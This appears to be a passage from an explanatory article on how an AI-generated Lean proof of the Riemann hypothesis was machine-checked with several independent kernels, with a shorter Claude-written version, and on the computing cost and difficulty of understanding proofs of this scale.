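Lean 4.36 included older copies of con-leche and con-ron that didn't support one reflexive inductive type in the proof. A value of such a type can contain a function that returns more values of the same type. For example, a node in a tree can have a branch for each natural number. A newer version of con-leche supported the type and accepted the proof.

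The included copy of lean4lean failed before it reached the proof because it couldn't find `Decidable.intro` in the older core library that the proof used. Lean 4.35 had changed the definition of `Decidable`, which probably explains the error. Sutherland rebuilt lean4lean with the proof's Lean version, and it worked.

That copy then reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 modules. All five used `decide +kernel`, which sends a calculation directly to the kernel. Sutherland raised the limit and they passed. A higher limit gives the checker more time without changing its rules, so an invalid calculation would still have failed.

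The two Lean kernels were slow on the export because each uses only one processor thread. According to Maier (2026) in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, they and the kernel stage of Comparator were still running on the morning of November 22. This conflicts with the joint statement, published a day earlier, which listed Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export. However, the same kernel had already accepted every module during the replay.

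By November 22, con-ron had also accepted the export. A second build, in a sandbox without network access, had produced exactly the same file as the first. This made it unlikely that the author's code had tampered with the earlier build.

People had also combined the proof with an existing formalization to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Under this inequality, the sum of the divisors of n is less than e^γ · n · log log n for every n above 5,040. The combined proof passed a full Comparator run, which is also some evidence that Mathlib's statement has the consequences mathematicians expect.

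#### The 76,000-line version

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter proof, written with Claude, of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length, and a more readable edition has about 300,000.

Rubinstein checked the compact edition the next day. All 794 modules compiled and passed a replay, and the five theorems depended only on the standard axioms. Comparator's `--paranoid` mode took five hours. It matched all five statements to the challenge, and all six kernels it ran accepted the proof. Rubinstein's computer cluster didn't allow the sandbox, but Sutherland ran the same check in a sandbox, and it passed on two machines.

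The unfinished runs on Alpöge's original 17 million lines could still reveal a problem there, but they matter much less now that a proof of the same theorems has passed the full set of checks.

### What scale changes

Most people don't have a computer that can build proofs of this size. Checking a finished proof is much easier, as these examples show.

| Task | Hardware | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
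| Build the Fermat proof from source | 96 cores, 512 GiB of memory | 5 hours 52 minutes |
| Check the Riemann export with nanoda | 80 threads | 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| Check the Riemann export with con-leche | 64 threads, about 50 GB of memory | 3 minutes 15 seconds |

The Fermat build used about 563 core-hours, which would cost about $28 to rent at five cents per core-hour. The Next Web estimates that the text the agents generated would have cost about $300,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Checking is therefore cheap compared with writing the proof, but an ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory doesn't have enough for either task.

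Some of the checking work is unnecessary because Lean has to compile every copy of duplicated code. About a fifth of the lines in the Fermat proof files are exact copies of declarations from elsewhere in the project, and more than 300 files declare the same basic lemma. The short Riemann proof suggests that rewriting can remove much of this work, but its Comparator run still took five hours, so a short source file can still require a lot of computing.

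Scale also makes rare failures almost certain. The step limit stopped only five Riemann modules, about one in 35,000, so a small project would probably never have encountered it. But a project passes only if all its modules do, so somebody had to find out why those five had stopped.

#### Why the export matters

With an export, only one person has to build the project. Everyone else can check the result without repeating the searches that tactics used to find the proof terms.

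Sutherland published the Riemann export as a 7.7 GB download. Someone with Lean 4.36, about 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space can run Comparator on it without building the project. Con-leche needs about half as much memory.

The person checking the export doesn't have to trust Sutherland. If the export contains a valid proof of the statements in a trusted challenge, those statements are true wherever the file came from. Its origin matters only to someone who wants to know whether Alpöge's source code produces the same proof, and the matching exports from dozens of builds show that it does.

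The export also gives people a fixed file to check, whereas thousands of source files can stop working when Lean or Mathlib changes, as the Fermat project's move to Lean 4.33 showed. But the trouble with the included copy of lean4lean shows that checkers may still need to match the Lean version that produced the export.

#### A day to certify, much longer to understand

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof on November 21, about 21 hours after Sutherland's build finished. They could work quickly because computers can check many modules at once and nobody has to understand how the argument fits together. The longest chain of imports has length 203, so most of the 175,187 modules can compile without waiting for a long series of others.

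People can't divide up understanding a proof in the same way. Alpöge acknowledged that he hadn't mastered large parts of the argument. He drafted a written version with Claude that ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. He chose not to publish it.

The early guides cover only part of the proof. Rubinstein's working draft explains the argument for the zeta function in 265 pages but depends on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't fully prove. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components and links them to the Lean code. It identifies one estimate about prime numbers as the hard part. The remaining steps use that estimate to show that no zero can lie off the critical line.

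On the same day, according to Torres, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo argued for the generalized Riemann hypothesis without using AI. About eight hours later, Vakil reported that several readers had found problems in it with the help of AI models. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months.

Number theorists had already studied Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for three decades, and Buzzard was 99.9% sure that it was correct. Anthropic's version followed a published account from 1995, so the machine checks added little to his confidence in the theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had only the machine checks to rely on.
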